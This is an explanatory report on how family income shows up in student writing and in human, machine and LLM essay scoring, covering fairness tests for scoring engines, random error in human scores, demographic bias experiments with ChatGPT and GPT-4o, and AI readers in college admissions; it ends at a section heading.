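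If GPT-4o tends to repair weak arguments while it polishes them, its rewrites will narrow the content gap between the two groups, and some of that gap will be counted as style. This error would make the content share too low, while the treatment of length and prompts probably makes it too high. No one has measured the size of the first error, so the true share could be above or below 69 percent, though the effect of prompts alone makes a lower figure more likely.

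### What if every student could polish an essay with a chatbot?

The plain rewrites give a rough answer, because GPT-4o was told to rewrite each essay without changing its meaning. This is similar to a student asking a chatbot to polish a draft. On average, the plain rewrites received higher predicted scores than the originals and about the same as the level 4 rewrites. Predicted scores rose about 0.11 points more for low-income students than for higher-income students.

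In that analysis, polishing every essay reduced the gap from 0.67 points to about 0.52 when the same engine scored everyone. About 76 to 78 percent of the gap remained, depending on the calculation. In grade 11, where style mattered most, 57 percent remained. If only higher-income students polished their essays, the gap would grow by the full amount they gained.

These predictions come from engines trained on students' own writing. Human readers might react differently to many essays in the same fluent style, perhaps by paying more attention to ideas or by distrusting the polish.

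Students may also ask a chatbot for more than polish. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 adults write about whether money leads to happiness and gave a random subset access to GPT-4o mini. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heaviest users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. But a chatbot that adds or removes arguments changes content as well as wording, and the estimate of 0.52 points doesn't include that effect.

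### Is academic style part of the skill?

Even if the style share is 26 percent, whether it reflects skill or a confound depends on what a writing test should measure. Measurement specialists and sociolinguists tend to approach that question differently.

One view is that the style gap is no more a measurement error than any other gap in skill, because style is part of what the tests were designed to measure. PERSUADE's rubric, for example, rewards skillful use of language, and New York's education department (NYSED) expects the best seventh-grade essays to maintain a formal style with "stylistically sophisticated language".

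Another argument for scoring style is practical. A well-built sentence can show which reason supports which conclusion, and Kunievsky and Pertusi point out that complicated ideas often need more elaborate language. A test that ignored expression would miss some of the writer's ability to make an argument understood, and students would learn little from it about how readers outside school will receive their work.

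Sociolinguists object that a rubric's definition of good writing can't settle the question. Every dialect has regular rules, and a sentence can be clear without following those of academic English. Schools have chosen to reward a style that some children hear at home and others mainly in class. If a rubric's writers make that style part of the construct, the advantage it gives higher-income students no longer counts as a confound, even though the students and their essays haven't changed.

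GPT-4o's rewrites give some support to this objection. The level 1 instructions were to include errors that make the text difficult or impossible to understand, but the published example contains "gotta", "cause" for "because", and "it give students more free time", which are all easy to understand. They are common in informal speech, and some dialects, including African American English, regularly leave the *-s* off such verbs. At least some of what the method measures as poor style is therefore informal or nonstandard English rather than unclear writing.

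The measurement case is weaker for tests of other skills. The 2022 PISA assessment of 15-year-olds tested creative thinking in more than 60 countries and found a sizable socioeconomic gap. *Is it really true that students from low socioeconomic status (SES) are less creative …?* points out that students also needed strong reading and writing skills to do well. If the test is meant to measure the originality of students' ideas, credit for polished writing is a confound by the measurement specialists' own standard.

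Both sides could accept that a run-on sentence that hides the writer's point is bad writing. They disagree about clear but informal wording such as "gotta". A useful test would be whether a feature helps readers follow the argument, including readers who didn't grow up with academic English. The decomposition can't be used for that test, because each rewrite changed vocabulary, sentence structure and errors together. Skill accounts for 95 percent of the gap if all of the style difference counts as skill, and at most 69 percent if only content does. The content share is lower among students who answered the same prompt.

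## Do machines score low-income students lower than human readers do?

Machines score low-income students slightly lower on the comparison that matters most, though the difference may not be real. When a scoring engine marked school essays from the PERSUADE collection, low-income students got machine scores about 0.10 standard deviations lower than other students who had received the same human scores. Random error in the human scores could produce a difference of about that size even if the engine were unbiased. There is less evidence about income and LLM graders, because many studies of these graders have tested language or race instead.

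### Four fairness tests

Testers can compare machine and human scores in several ways, and their choice can determine which group seems disadvantaged. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) proposed the first three tests in this table and linked the third to an older test of single features. For each essay, $M$ is the machine score and $H$ is the human score.

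| Test | What testers compare between groups | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Average of $(M-H)^2$ | The machine makes larger errors for one group |
| Overall score difference | Average of $M-H$ | One group does better or worse when a machine replaces the readers |
| Conditional gap | Average of $M$ among students with the same $H$ | Students whom readers rated equally get different machine scores |
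| Differential feature functioning | Average of one feature, such as word count, among students with the same score | The feature may favor one group |

The tests can give different results for the same engine. Suppose an engine moved each PERSUADE essay's human score a quarter of the way toward the overall average of 3.34. Low-income students' average would rise from 2.98 to 3.07, and higher-income students' average would fall from 3.65 to 3.57. By the overall score difference, the engine would favor low-income students. But the conditional gap would be zero, because any two students with the same human score would also get the same machine score.

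Loukina and her co-authors found the same pattern in a simulation based on an English speaking test. They added random noise to human scores, which ran from 1 to 4, and used the result to predict the original scores. The model had no information about native language, but German speakers, who averaged 3.35 from human raters, got machine scores 0.13 standard deviations too low. Japanese speakers, who averaged 2.29, got scores 0.11 too high. Both figures exceed 0.10, a common limit for such differences. The model had pulled high and low scores toward the middle, and it showed no significant gap between language groups among speakers with the same human score.

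The tests can even give opposite results. When Loukina and colleagues tried a real speech-scoring engine, German speakers seemed to lose relative to Spanish speakers on the overall score difference (an estimate of −0.11), but they gained when compared with Spanish speakers who had the same human score (+0.16).

A model can also pass the overall test by being unfair. Another simulated model scored people using only their home country and the country where they took the test, not what they said. In the overall test, native language explained just 0.2 percent of the variation in its errors, because the model gave people roughly the average score for their country. In the conditional test, native language explained 21 percent. An engine that guessed each student's income and gave everyone their group's average would also pass the overall test, but it would score strong low-income writers too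 low.

Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, explain the conflict using the idea of a true score, the average score an essay would get from all possible readers. Under a standard called separation, essays with the same true score should get the same machine scores on average, whatever group the writers belong to. Under another standard, sufficiency, essays with the same machine score should have the same average true score in every group. An engine that predicts as accurately as possible may use any helpful clue, including clues to family background. Its predictions can then be right on average for each group even though two equally good essays from different groups get different scores.

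They reject a stricter standard, that every group have the same distribution of machine scores, because it would be unfair to a group that actually wrote better. They also report that the most common fairness check is the overall score difference in standard deviations, which was the only check required in a recent competition to score answers from NAEP, the federal test. But this difference can be small even when separation fails, or large when it holds.

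Differential feature functioning is more useful for finding the cause of a problem. Johnson and McCaffrey built a simple engine that scored middle school students' answers to reading questions using the letter pairs in each answer. On one question, scored on a four-point scale, the engine gave Asian students about 0.22 points more than American Indian and Alaska Native students with the same true score. Four of the five letter pairs that contributed most, including "tw" and "mo", appeared in words from the question, such as "two" and "more". Asian students repeated the question's words more often, which raised their engine scores.

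That example concerns race, but testers could use the same method to see whether low-income students write fewer words than others with the same score. A difference wouldn't prove bias by itself, because one group might really be better at the skill that word count reflects, even when the overall scores match.

### Audits by economic status

*A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied the first three tests to engines that scored upper elementary students' essays for their use of evidence from a text. One engine used hand-made features, one was a neural network, and one combined the two. Each showed different biases, which across the three involved gender, race and socioeconomic status. The essays came from a private collection and answered a single prompt, so it is hard to know how far the results apply elsewhere.

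Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, ran a much larger audit with 20,626 PERSUADE essays on 12 prompts. They trained nine engines and tested each for differences by gender, race, economic status, English learner status and disability. Economic status was the trait most often associated with bias. The last three columns show the number of prompts, out of 12, on which each test found a significant difference by economic status.

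| Engine | Average QWK | Overall accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on essays from the same prompt** | | | | |
| SVM (hand-made features) | 0.73 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SkipFlow (neural network) | 0.74 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| CNN-LSTM (neural network) | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R²BERT (language model) | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| BERT, first three layers (language model) | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
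| **Trained on essays from other prompts** | | | | |
| SVM (fewer features) | 0.74 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RankSVM (hand-made features) | 0.58 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| PAES (neural network) | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| TDNN (two-stage system) | 0.45 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The most accurate engine, the shortened version of BERT, had no significant overall score difference on any prompt but had a conditional gap on three. Both SVM engines, which calculate scores from hand-made features, showed the reverse pattern. Accuracy is a poor guide to fairness here, since SkipFlow agreed with human readers about as well as the first SVM did but had an overall score difference on ten prompts instead of two.

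Of the 108 tests for a conditional gap, one for each of nine engines on each of 12 prompts, 17 were significant. Chance alone would produce about five at a 5 percent threshold. The gaps were not large. On the nine prompts for which Yang and colleagues printed full results, economic status explained 0.5 to 2.8 percent of the variation in scoring errors wherever the conditional gap was significant. For an engine with an average error of 0.44 points, 2 percent corresponds to a gap of very roughly 0.16 points on the six-point scale.

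These percentages do not show which group got the lower scores, because a share of variation is positive whichever group scored lower. The audit also compared the average size of the errors in each group, but larger errors could mean scores that were too high or too low. The paper gives two opposite interpretations of this measure's sign. So although the audit is good evidence that some engines treat the groups differently, it does little to show which group is scored lower.

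Kwako and Ormerod found that their engine, XLNet, scored low-income students lower than higher-income students when the essays in the test set were weighted so that both groups had the same distribution of human scores. This conditional gap was 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.11 points.

The gap was five times its standard error of 0.02, which would normally be strong evidence of a difference, but it was not statistically significant. This is likely because the study estimated more than 90 group differences and used a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. A smaller gap of 0.07 between Black and White students was significant because the estimate was more precise. The result for economic status does not show that there is no difference.

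Low-income students got the lower machine scores on all 11 prompts with an estimate, by between 0.04 and 0.27 standard deviations, which also suggests that the gap wasn't due to chance. The gap was largest on the prompt about driverless cars, even though a separate model could barely predict from those essays which students were low-income. A gap can evidently appear even when low-income students are hard to identify from their writing.

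### How random error makes a fair engine look biased

A student who gets a 5 from human readers may have a true score of 5, or a true score of 4 and some luck with the readers. Luck is more likely to explain a 5 in a group that rarely gets them. Low-income students with a human score of 5 will therefore tend to have slightly lower true scores than higher-income students with a 5. An engine that judged every essay correctly would give the low-income students slightly lower scores and appear biased.

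To work out the size of this effect, write each human score as a true score plus random error:

$$H=T+e,\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of the human scores, the share of their variation that comes from true differences between essays. If a group has an average score of $\mu_g$, the best estimate of a member's true score lies between the score the readers gave and the group average:

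$$E[T\mid H,g]=\mu_g+r(H-\mu_g)=rH+(1-r)\mu_g$$

Suppose that an unbiased engine gives each essay its true score on average. For students with the same human score, $rH$ is the same in both groups and cancels, which leaves

$$E[M\mid H,\text{higher}]-E[M\mid H,\text{low}]=(1-r)(\mu_{\text{higher}}-\mu_{\text{low}})$$

The groups in PERSUADE differ by 0.60 standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.85, an unbiased engine would show a conditional gap of (1 − 0.85) × 0.60, or 0.09 standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.75, the gap would be 0.15.

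With a reliability of 0.80, low-income students who get a 5 would have an average true score of about 4.60 (0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 2.98). For higher-income students who get a 5, the average would be about 4.73.

That range of reliabilities is reasonable for PERSUADE. The QWK of 0.745 between two readers suggests a reliability of about 0.75 for one reader's scores, as long as readers use the scale in the same way. Averaging two readers would raise it to

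$$\frac{2\times0.745}{1+0.745}\approx0.85$$

Two readers produce the final scores and a third settles disagreements, so the scores' reliability is probably toward the upper end. XLNet's conditional gap of 0.10 is almost exactly what an unbiased engine would produce. It is also unsurprising that the gap ran in the same direction on all 11 prompts, because random error pushes it that way wherever higher-income students score higher.

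A small real bias remains possible. Among students who answered the same prompt, the average score gap is only 0.47 points, or about 0.42 standard deviations. With a gap that size, random error would produce a conditional gap of between 0.06 and 0.11, which could account for all of the observed 0.10 or leave about 0.04 attributable to the engine.

The calculation assumes that human errors are random, equally large in both groups and unrelated to the engine's errors. It also assumes that true scores follow roughly a bell curve with the same spread in each group, which cannot be exactly right on a scale that runs only from 1 to 6. Finally, it assumes that the engine's scores rise by one point for each extra point of true score. If they rose by only 0.8 points, the false gap would be a fifth smaller.

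Johnson and McCaffrey warn that this problem affects the conditional test that Loukina and colleagues proposed, which is also the one Yang and colleagues used. They recommend estimating the random error and removing it. When two readers score the same essays, half of the average squared difference between them estimates the variance of one reader's errors:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e)=\tfrac12\,E\big[(H_1-H_2)^2\big]$$

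Errors-in-variables regression subtracts the variance due to measurement error from the variance of the human scores before estimating the gap between groups. The result approximates a comparison of students with the same true score. Only some essays need a second reader. In one example, second readers scored about 5 percent of the more than 16,000 answers to each question.

Other methods also make the correction. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) describes one that combines the human and machine scores into a single quantity that holds the available information about the true score, then checks for differences between groups. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) presents a more recent method designed for small samples. Corrected tests can still disagree.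 On one of Johnson and McCaffrey's three questions, a method based on a structural equation model found significant unfairness, but errors-in-variables regression did not.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Kwako and Ormerod corrected for random error. Correcting for it would have been difficult with the public PERSUADE data, which include only the final score for each essay, not the two readers' separate scores. Releasing the separate scores would let researchers estimate how much of the 0.10 comes from the engine.

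### GPT-4o on 5,200 essays

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a grader on about 5,200 essays by American middle and high school students. The researchers, most of them at The Learning Agency, kept these essays out of the public dataset so that the model could not have seen their scores in training. The prompt included a rubric, a sample essay for each score from 1 to 6 and the percentage of essays that receive each score.

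Economically disadvantaged students got lower automated scores than other students, with a standardized difference of 0.375. Burleigh and colleagues describe this difference as too small to matter in practice because it is below 0.5, a conventional mark for a medium-sized difference. They report reaching the same conclusion from human scores.

But we can tell little about bias from the size of this difference, because the comparison did not match students on their human scores. If one group's essays are better, an unbiased grader should give that group higher scores on average. If the grader is also inconsistent, the standardized difference in its scores will be smaller than the true one. For example, if the true difference was 0.54 and the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the essays' true quality, the difference in machine scores would be about 0.7 × 0.54, or 0.38, without any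 bias. If the true difference was smaller, a machine difference of 0.38 could mean that GPT-4o was marking low-income students down.

For every demographic group, including economically disadvantaged students, GPT-4o's average score was close to the human readers' average. Most of the differences were statistically significant but small. Replacing the readers with GPT-4o would therefore not have lowered low-income students' average score by much.

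But averages can hide what happens to the best and worst essays. GPT-4o gave more 3s and 4s than human readers did, and fewer 1s, 2s and 5s. It gave no 6s at all, so essays that human readers scored 6 got a lower score from GPT-4o, whatever the writer's family income. Burleigh and her co-authors point out, however, that students from groups with historically lower scores may have more to lose when a grader doesn't give them the high scores a person would have.

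The standardized difference doesn't show this bunching, because it divides the gap by the spread of the machine's own scores. If GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, a standardized difference of 0.375 would be a gap of 0.30 points. With a standard deviation of 1.1, which is typical of human scores in PERSUADE, the gap would be 0.41 points. A grader that bunches its scores can narrow the gap in points without being any better at recognizing good writing by low-income students.

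### The same essay with a different student attached

Keeping the writing the same makes it easier to test whether an LLM grader's scores depend on a student's income. Melissa Warr of New Mexico State University and two colleagues gave ChatGPT identical samples of student writing and varied the description of the student's race, class background and type of school. Scores for students described as Black and those described as White did not differ significantly, according to Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*. Scores did differ substantially between students described as low-income or as attending public schools and those described as affluent and attending elite private schools.

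Since the texts were identical, writing skill cannot explain the gaps. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of bias than any comparison of real students' scores, but it only tests the effect of labeling a student's family income. A testing program has no reason to include that label, though a teacher might do so without thinking, for example by asking a chatbot to grade work from a class at "a high-poverty school".

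The descriptions may also have affected scores partly because ChatGPT compared each student with the ones before. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) notes that the order of the prompts within a conversation influenced the scores. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old.

Later models may respond differently. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a study presented at a conference in March 2026, used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 to score writing by 652 adolescents on a 100-point scale. The writing was not school essays but answers to questions about personal growth, collected for a mental health study. Adding demographic descriptions raised scores by about 2.2 points on average. Using a rubric lowered them by about 3 points, and doing both left them roughly unchanged.

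The original study had not recorded family income, so the researchers simulated it. Scores rose at different simulated income levels, which suggests that the models scored more leniently when given any personal information. This doesn't show whether they were equally lenient toward rich and poor students. The result also doesn't refute Warr's, because it came from different models, texts and descriptions.

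Other experiments changed cues to a student's identity but not to income. In *GenAI is Racist. Period* (2024), Mishra, Warr and Oster used two passages that were identical except that the student warmed up with rap music in one and classical music in the other. They treat the type of music as a cue to race, although a grader could also associate it with class. According to FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds*, Stanford researchers gave four AI models 600 middle school essays, then submitted each essay 12 more times with different descriptions of the student. The researchers measured changes in written feedback, not scores.

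### Guessing the writer from the text

An LLM grader may not need to be told a student's demographics if it can infer them from the essay. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to guess students' gender and whether English was their first language. When it gave an answer other than "uncertain", it was right about language in 75 to 87 percent of cases and about gender in 86 to 96 percent.

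On some sets of essays, GPT-4o's scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. One explanation is that recognizing the writer's background influenced the score. Another is that essays with many signs of a second language are easier to identify and harder to score as human readers do. Researchers could test these explanations by adding a false label about the writer's background to the same essay.

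In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on 12,100 TOEFL essays after it had been trained for scoring on 480 scored essays. Within every proficiency band, speakers of European languages got higher scores than speakers of East Asian languages. The gap could reflect bias, but random error in the human scores could also contribute. The bands are also broad, so writers in the same band may differ in skill.

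Jadhav and colleagues avoided that difficulty by rewriting answers without changing their content, and both LLM graders still took points off for informal English. If low-income students use more informal English, such a grader would put them at a disadvantage even without any information about their families. But the researchers wrote the answers themselves, so the experiment can't show how many points real low-income students would lose.

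| Study | What differed between the essays or students | Did it test income? |
|---|---|---|
| Burleigh and colleagues | Recorded economic status | Yes, but without matching students on human scores |
| Warr's experiment, described by Mishra | Descriptions of race, class and school | Yes, as a label |
| *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* | Demographic descriptions | Yes, with simulated status |
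| Mishra and colleagues | One word about music | No, a cue to race |
| Stanford experiment, described by FutureEd | Descriptions including race and gender | No, and it measured feedback |
| *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* | Gender and first language | No |
| Gayed | First language | No |
| Jadhav and colleagues | Style of the same answer | No |

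None of these studies compares an LLM grader's scores for real low-income and higher-income students who wrote equally well. Burleigh and her co-authors suggest that future studies of racial differences control for the quality of the work, which would also help in studying income. Researchers would also have to correct for random error in the human scores, or they would risk finding a bias that isn't there.

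### Biases that readers and machines share

Every comparison with human scores has a blind spot. Suppose readers unfairly take 0.2 points off low-income students' essays and the engine learns to do the same. If an essay by one of these students deserves a score of $Q$, readers and engine both give it $Q-0.2$ on average:

$$M-H=(Q-0.2)-(Q-0.2)=0$$

The bias cancels. The overall score difference is zero, and so is the conditional gap once testers correct for random error.

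An engine that gave each essay the score it deserved could fail the same check. It would score low-income students 0.2 points higher than the readers do. That is about 0.18 standard deviations, well above the usual limit of 0.10, and a testing program might reject the engine for favoring those students. Kwako and Ormerod accept that XLNet might be fairer than human readers for this reason.

Johnson and McCaffrey's corrected tests do not solve this problem either. They define the true score as the average over human readers, so a bias that most readers share is part of the true score. Testing programs can check individual readers by mixing in essays that several experts have already scored. This can identify a reader who is harsher than the experts, but not a prejudice the experts share. Johnson and McCaffrey think engines are more likely to copy human biases than to correct them.

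Mei Tan, who led the Stanford study of feedback, told The Hechinger Report that LLM graders "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit." Teachers may also soften criticism for students from some backgrounds because they don't want to seem unfair or discouraging. So an LLM grader and a teacher could agree about a student even when both are wrong.

Testers need evidence from outside the scoring process to find a bias that human readers and the engine share. They could check whether scores predict later performance equally well for both income groups. If low-income students with a 3 later wrote better college papers than other students with a 3, both the readers and the engine probably underrated them. However, whoever marked the papers would have to be free of the same bias, and students who reach college are not typical of all test takers.

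## What do college application essays reveal about income, now that chatbots help write them?

In data from 2016, the text of college application essays predicted family income slightly better than SAT scores did, even when applicants wrote almost exactly the same number of words. Chatbots have since made the writing of low-income and higher-income applicants look more alike, but at one engineering school the gap between their admission rates grew in the first full application cycle after ChatGPT's release. Software that rates application essays could respond to signs of income or ignore them, depending on what its developers train it to reward.

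### Essays from before ChatGPT

In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) studied 59,723 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. The applicants reported their household income and answered four of eight essay prompts. Length clearly separates income groups in school essays, but it could explain little here because each essay was limited to 350 words and the average was 348.

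The researchers joined each applicant's four essays and measured their content with a topic model. The model groups words that tend to appear together, such as "baseball", "bat" and "glove", and estimates how much of a text belongs to each group. It produced 70 topics. For style, the researchers used 89 measures from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts punctuation and words in preset categories such as pronouns and verbs.

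Some topics had a clear link with income, but most had a stronger link with SAT scores. Since the two are related, part of a topic's link with income may only reflect the SAT. The partial correlation estimates how much would remain among applicants with the same SAT score:

$$r_{TI\cdot S}=\frac{r_{TI}-r_{TS}\,r_{IS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TS}^2)(1-r_{IS}^2)}}$$

Here $T$ is the topic, $I$ is income and $S$ is the SAT score. SAT scores explained 11.9 percent of the variation in income, so the correlation $r_{IS}$ is about 0.345. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for the published correlations.

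| Topic | Correlation with income | Correlation with SAT | With income, at the same SAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Seeking answers | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Human nature | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Helping others | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.03 |
| Education opportunity | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| Time management | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Tutoring groups | −0.25 | −0.42 | −0.12 |

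Abstract writing about human nature is associated with higher income almost entirely because it is associated with higher SAT scores. The topics that keep more of their link to income after accounting for SAT scores are mostly about applicants' circumstances, such as ties to China or a place in a tutoring program. A reader can infer something about an applicant's school and family from a topic like a tutoring program, but nothing about how well the applicant writes.

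Applicants with higher SAT scores used more commas (a correlation of 0.43), more words longer than six letters (0.38) and fewer verbs (−0.47). The correlations with income followed a similar pattern, so long words are associated with family advantage in application essays, as they are in school essays.

Alvero and colleagues then tested how well all the topics together, or all the style measures together, could predict income. They fitted each model on nine-tenths of the applicants, predicted the incomes of the other tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone. They reported the share of the variation in income that the predictions explained:

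$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is an applicant's income, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average income.

| Used to predict income | Number of variables | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing | 1 | 0.083 |
| SAT total | 1 | 0.119 |
| SAT math | 1 | 0.120 |
| Essay style | 89 | 0.129 |
| Essay topics | 69 | 0.161 |
| Topics and style together | 158 | 0.17 |

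None of these predictions comes close to identifying a particular applicant's income. With an $R^2$ of 0.161, the typical error is about 8 percent smaller than if the researchers had guessed the average income for everyone. With the SAT total, it is about 6 percent smaller. The incomes are also self-reported, which adds uncertainty. Alvero and colleagues left out 1,911 people who reported less than $10,000 because they suspected that many had made a mistake.

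The comparison between essays and the SAT is also uneven. The essay models combined dozens of variables, weighted to best predict income, while the SAT supplied a single score that no one chose for its ability to predict income. Testing the predictions on new applicants guards against chance patterns but doesn't remove this advantage. Of the essay topics with published correlations, none predicted income as well by itself as the SAT total did.

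An admissions office judges an essay, often with a single rating, rather than using its 70 topics to estimate income, so the fair comparison would be between essay ratings and SAT scores. Alvero and colleagues had neither essay ratings nor admission decisions. Mitchell Stevens, a co-author, had observed an admissions office about twenty years earlier and found that essays had a negligible role in final decisions. Essays may matter more now that many colleges no longer require test scores. The University of California decided in May 2021 to stop considering them at all.

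The essays predicted SAT scores much better than they predicted income. The $R^2$ for SAT scores was 0.49 using topics and 0.53 using topics and style together. Income does not fully explain the link between essays and SAT scores, because topics still explained up to 40 percent of the variation in scores among applicants in the same tenth of the income distribution. In the highest tenths the figure was between 25 and 30 percent, possibly because SAT scores vary less there. A college that drops the SAT but keeps the essay therefore still has much of the same information, including some of the SAT's information about income.

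### Does an essay rating inherit the signal?

Software can rate an essay without using everything the text reveals. Suppose a score $S$ is a weighted sum of essay features, each on a common scale. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $r_j$ is its correlation with income, then

$$\text{correlation of } S \text{ with income}=\frac{\sum_j w_j r_j}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the score. A feature with no weight adds nothing, and features linked to high and low income can cancel each other out.

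A score that depended only on the "Seeking answers" topic would have a correlation of 0.28 with income. If scores and incomes both followed a bell curve, applicants from the richer half of families would score about 0.45 standard deviations higher on average than those from the poorer half. A score that rewarded writing about helping others would slightly favor the poorer half.

Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, built essay ratings that had very little relation to income. They had 309,594 applications from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked which of seven personal qualities each one showed, including leadership, perseverance and "prosocial purpose" (wanting to help others). The researchers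 trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to predict those marks, then used the trained models to rate the other 306,463 essays.

The ratings differed between demographic groups by an average of 0.05 standard deviations when research assistants supplied the training marks, and 0.06 when admissions officers did. The same groups differed by an average of 0.38 on standardized tests and 0.17 on participation in activities outside school.

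The characteristics studied did not include family income. The closest measures were parental education and attendance at a Title I high school, which gets federal money because many of its students come from low-income families. The averages also cover race, gender and other traits, so they could hide a larger gap on a single personal quality. In the smaller sample, for example, women's ratings for prosocial purpose were more than a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men's.

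Inconsistent training marks probably don't explain the small differences. Admissions officers often disagreed, with agreement as low as 0.15 for goal pursuit on a scale where 1 is perfect. The research assistants agreed much more, between 0.57 and 0.83, and the models trained on their marks showed equally small differences.

Lira and colleagues favor a better explanation, that these qualities are spread more evenly across groups than topics and words are. A student who stocks shelves after school can show perseverance just as well as one who rows. The software looked for signs of a quality and did not judge how elegantly the applicant described it. Lira and colleagues also point out that the essays they studied were much shorter than those in the California study, covered a narrower subject and came from applicants to a wider range of colleges.

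Together, the seven ratings predicted graduation within six years only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. A model trained on the essay text itself reached 0.63. A college might prefer that model for its accuracy, but its predictions could draw on any clue in the essay. Signs of parental education would help it predict graduation, because applicants whose parents had degrees were more likely to graduate.

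The software could also make serious mistakes, such as giving an extremely high score for prosocial purpose to the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter". The applicants of 2008 had no reason to write for a machine, but Lira and colleagues expect that if such ratings counted, applicants would shape their essays to suit them, and those from advantaged families would be better placed to do so.

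### Colleges that use AI readers

Virginia Tech now uses an AI reader to score applicants. Louis Hickman, one of Lira's co-authors, leads the research team behind it. After three years of development and testing, Virginia Tech (2025) announced the system in July 2025 for students applying to enter in fall 2026. The university had just received a record 57,622 first-year applications.

Each applicant to Virginia Tech writes four short essays. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and one large language model score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. The university says in its *FAQs* (2025) that the AI only confirms the human score and that people make all final decisions.

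*After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that a human reader spends about two minutes on an essay, while the software can read about 250,000 essays in under an hour. Replacing one reader for every essay by 57,622 applicants would save about 7,700 hours, close to the university's estimate of at least 8,000.

The two-point rule catches large errors in individual scores, but it could miss a small, consistent bias. If the AI scored every low-income applicant one point too low, few of their essays would get another reader for that reason alone. The harm would depend on whether the AI's score counts when it is close to the human one, and the university's announcement and FAQ don't make this clear. If the university averages the two, a one-point error would lower the applicant's score by half a point, but a small bias would matter much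 less if the AI's score is only used to trigger extra readings.

Both documents describe the model as rigorously tested for accuracy and fairness, but neither includes results. A useful report would give the AI's average score minus the human reader's for applicants with and without fee waivers, and the share of each group's essays that went to a second person. The comparison would still miss any bias the AI shares with the university's readers.

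Other colleges use AI for different parts of the application, according to Gecker.

| University | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina at Chapel Hill | Provides "data points" about essays and transcripts | Trained evaluators review every application |
| Stony Brook | In tests, summarizes essays and recommendation letters | Admissions counselors use the summaries |
| Caltech | Interviews applicants on video about research projects they submit | Faculty review the interviews |

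North Carolina's use of AI is the closest to traditional essay scoring. In January 2025 its student newspaper reported that the university was using AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of applicants' essays. If so, the software measured the kinds of features that Alvero and colleagues linked to income, rather than the personal qualities that Lira and colleagues found to be more evenly spread. The effect on admissions depends on how much evaluators rely on the AI's evaluations.

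Software that summarizes essays without scoring them could also affect low-income applicants. Stony Brook hopes its summaries will point out hardships, such as a parent's death or caring for siblings, so that counselors can consider them when reading a transcript. If the summaries reliably include these hardships, they would help applicants whose circumstances a hurried reader might miss.

It is hard to know how many colleges use such tools. Some are adding them quietly, experts told Gecker, and several have asked Virginia Tech about its system while waiting to see how the public reacts. The National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section on AI to its ethics guide in fall 2025, urging colleges to be transparent and fair. In September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, for information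 on how colleges use AI in admissions (Mitchell, 2026, *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*).

An AI reader that sees the whole application might favor low-income applicants. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) asked four small open-weight models to admit or reject 30,000 invented applicants to 60 real colleges. When the prompt gave only a range for the college's acceptance rate, the odds of admission (the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection) were 1.9 to 5.9 times as high for applicants eligible for a fee waiver as for other applicants. One model, Llama 3.1, rejected almost everyone unless it had to explain its decisions.

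These profiles listed grades, test scores, activities and family background, but contained no essays. Like Warr's experiment with ChatGPT, the study therefore tested how the models responded to an explicit label. It can't show how an AI reader would treat the indirect signs of income in an essay.

### Whose writing do chatbots resemble?

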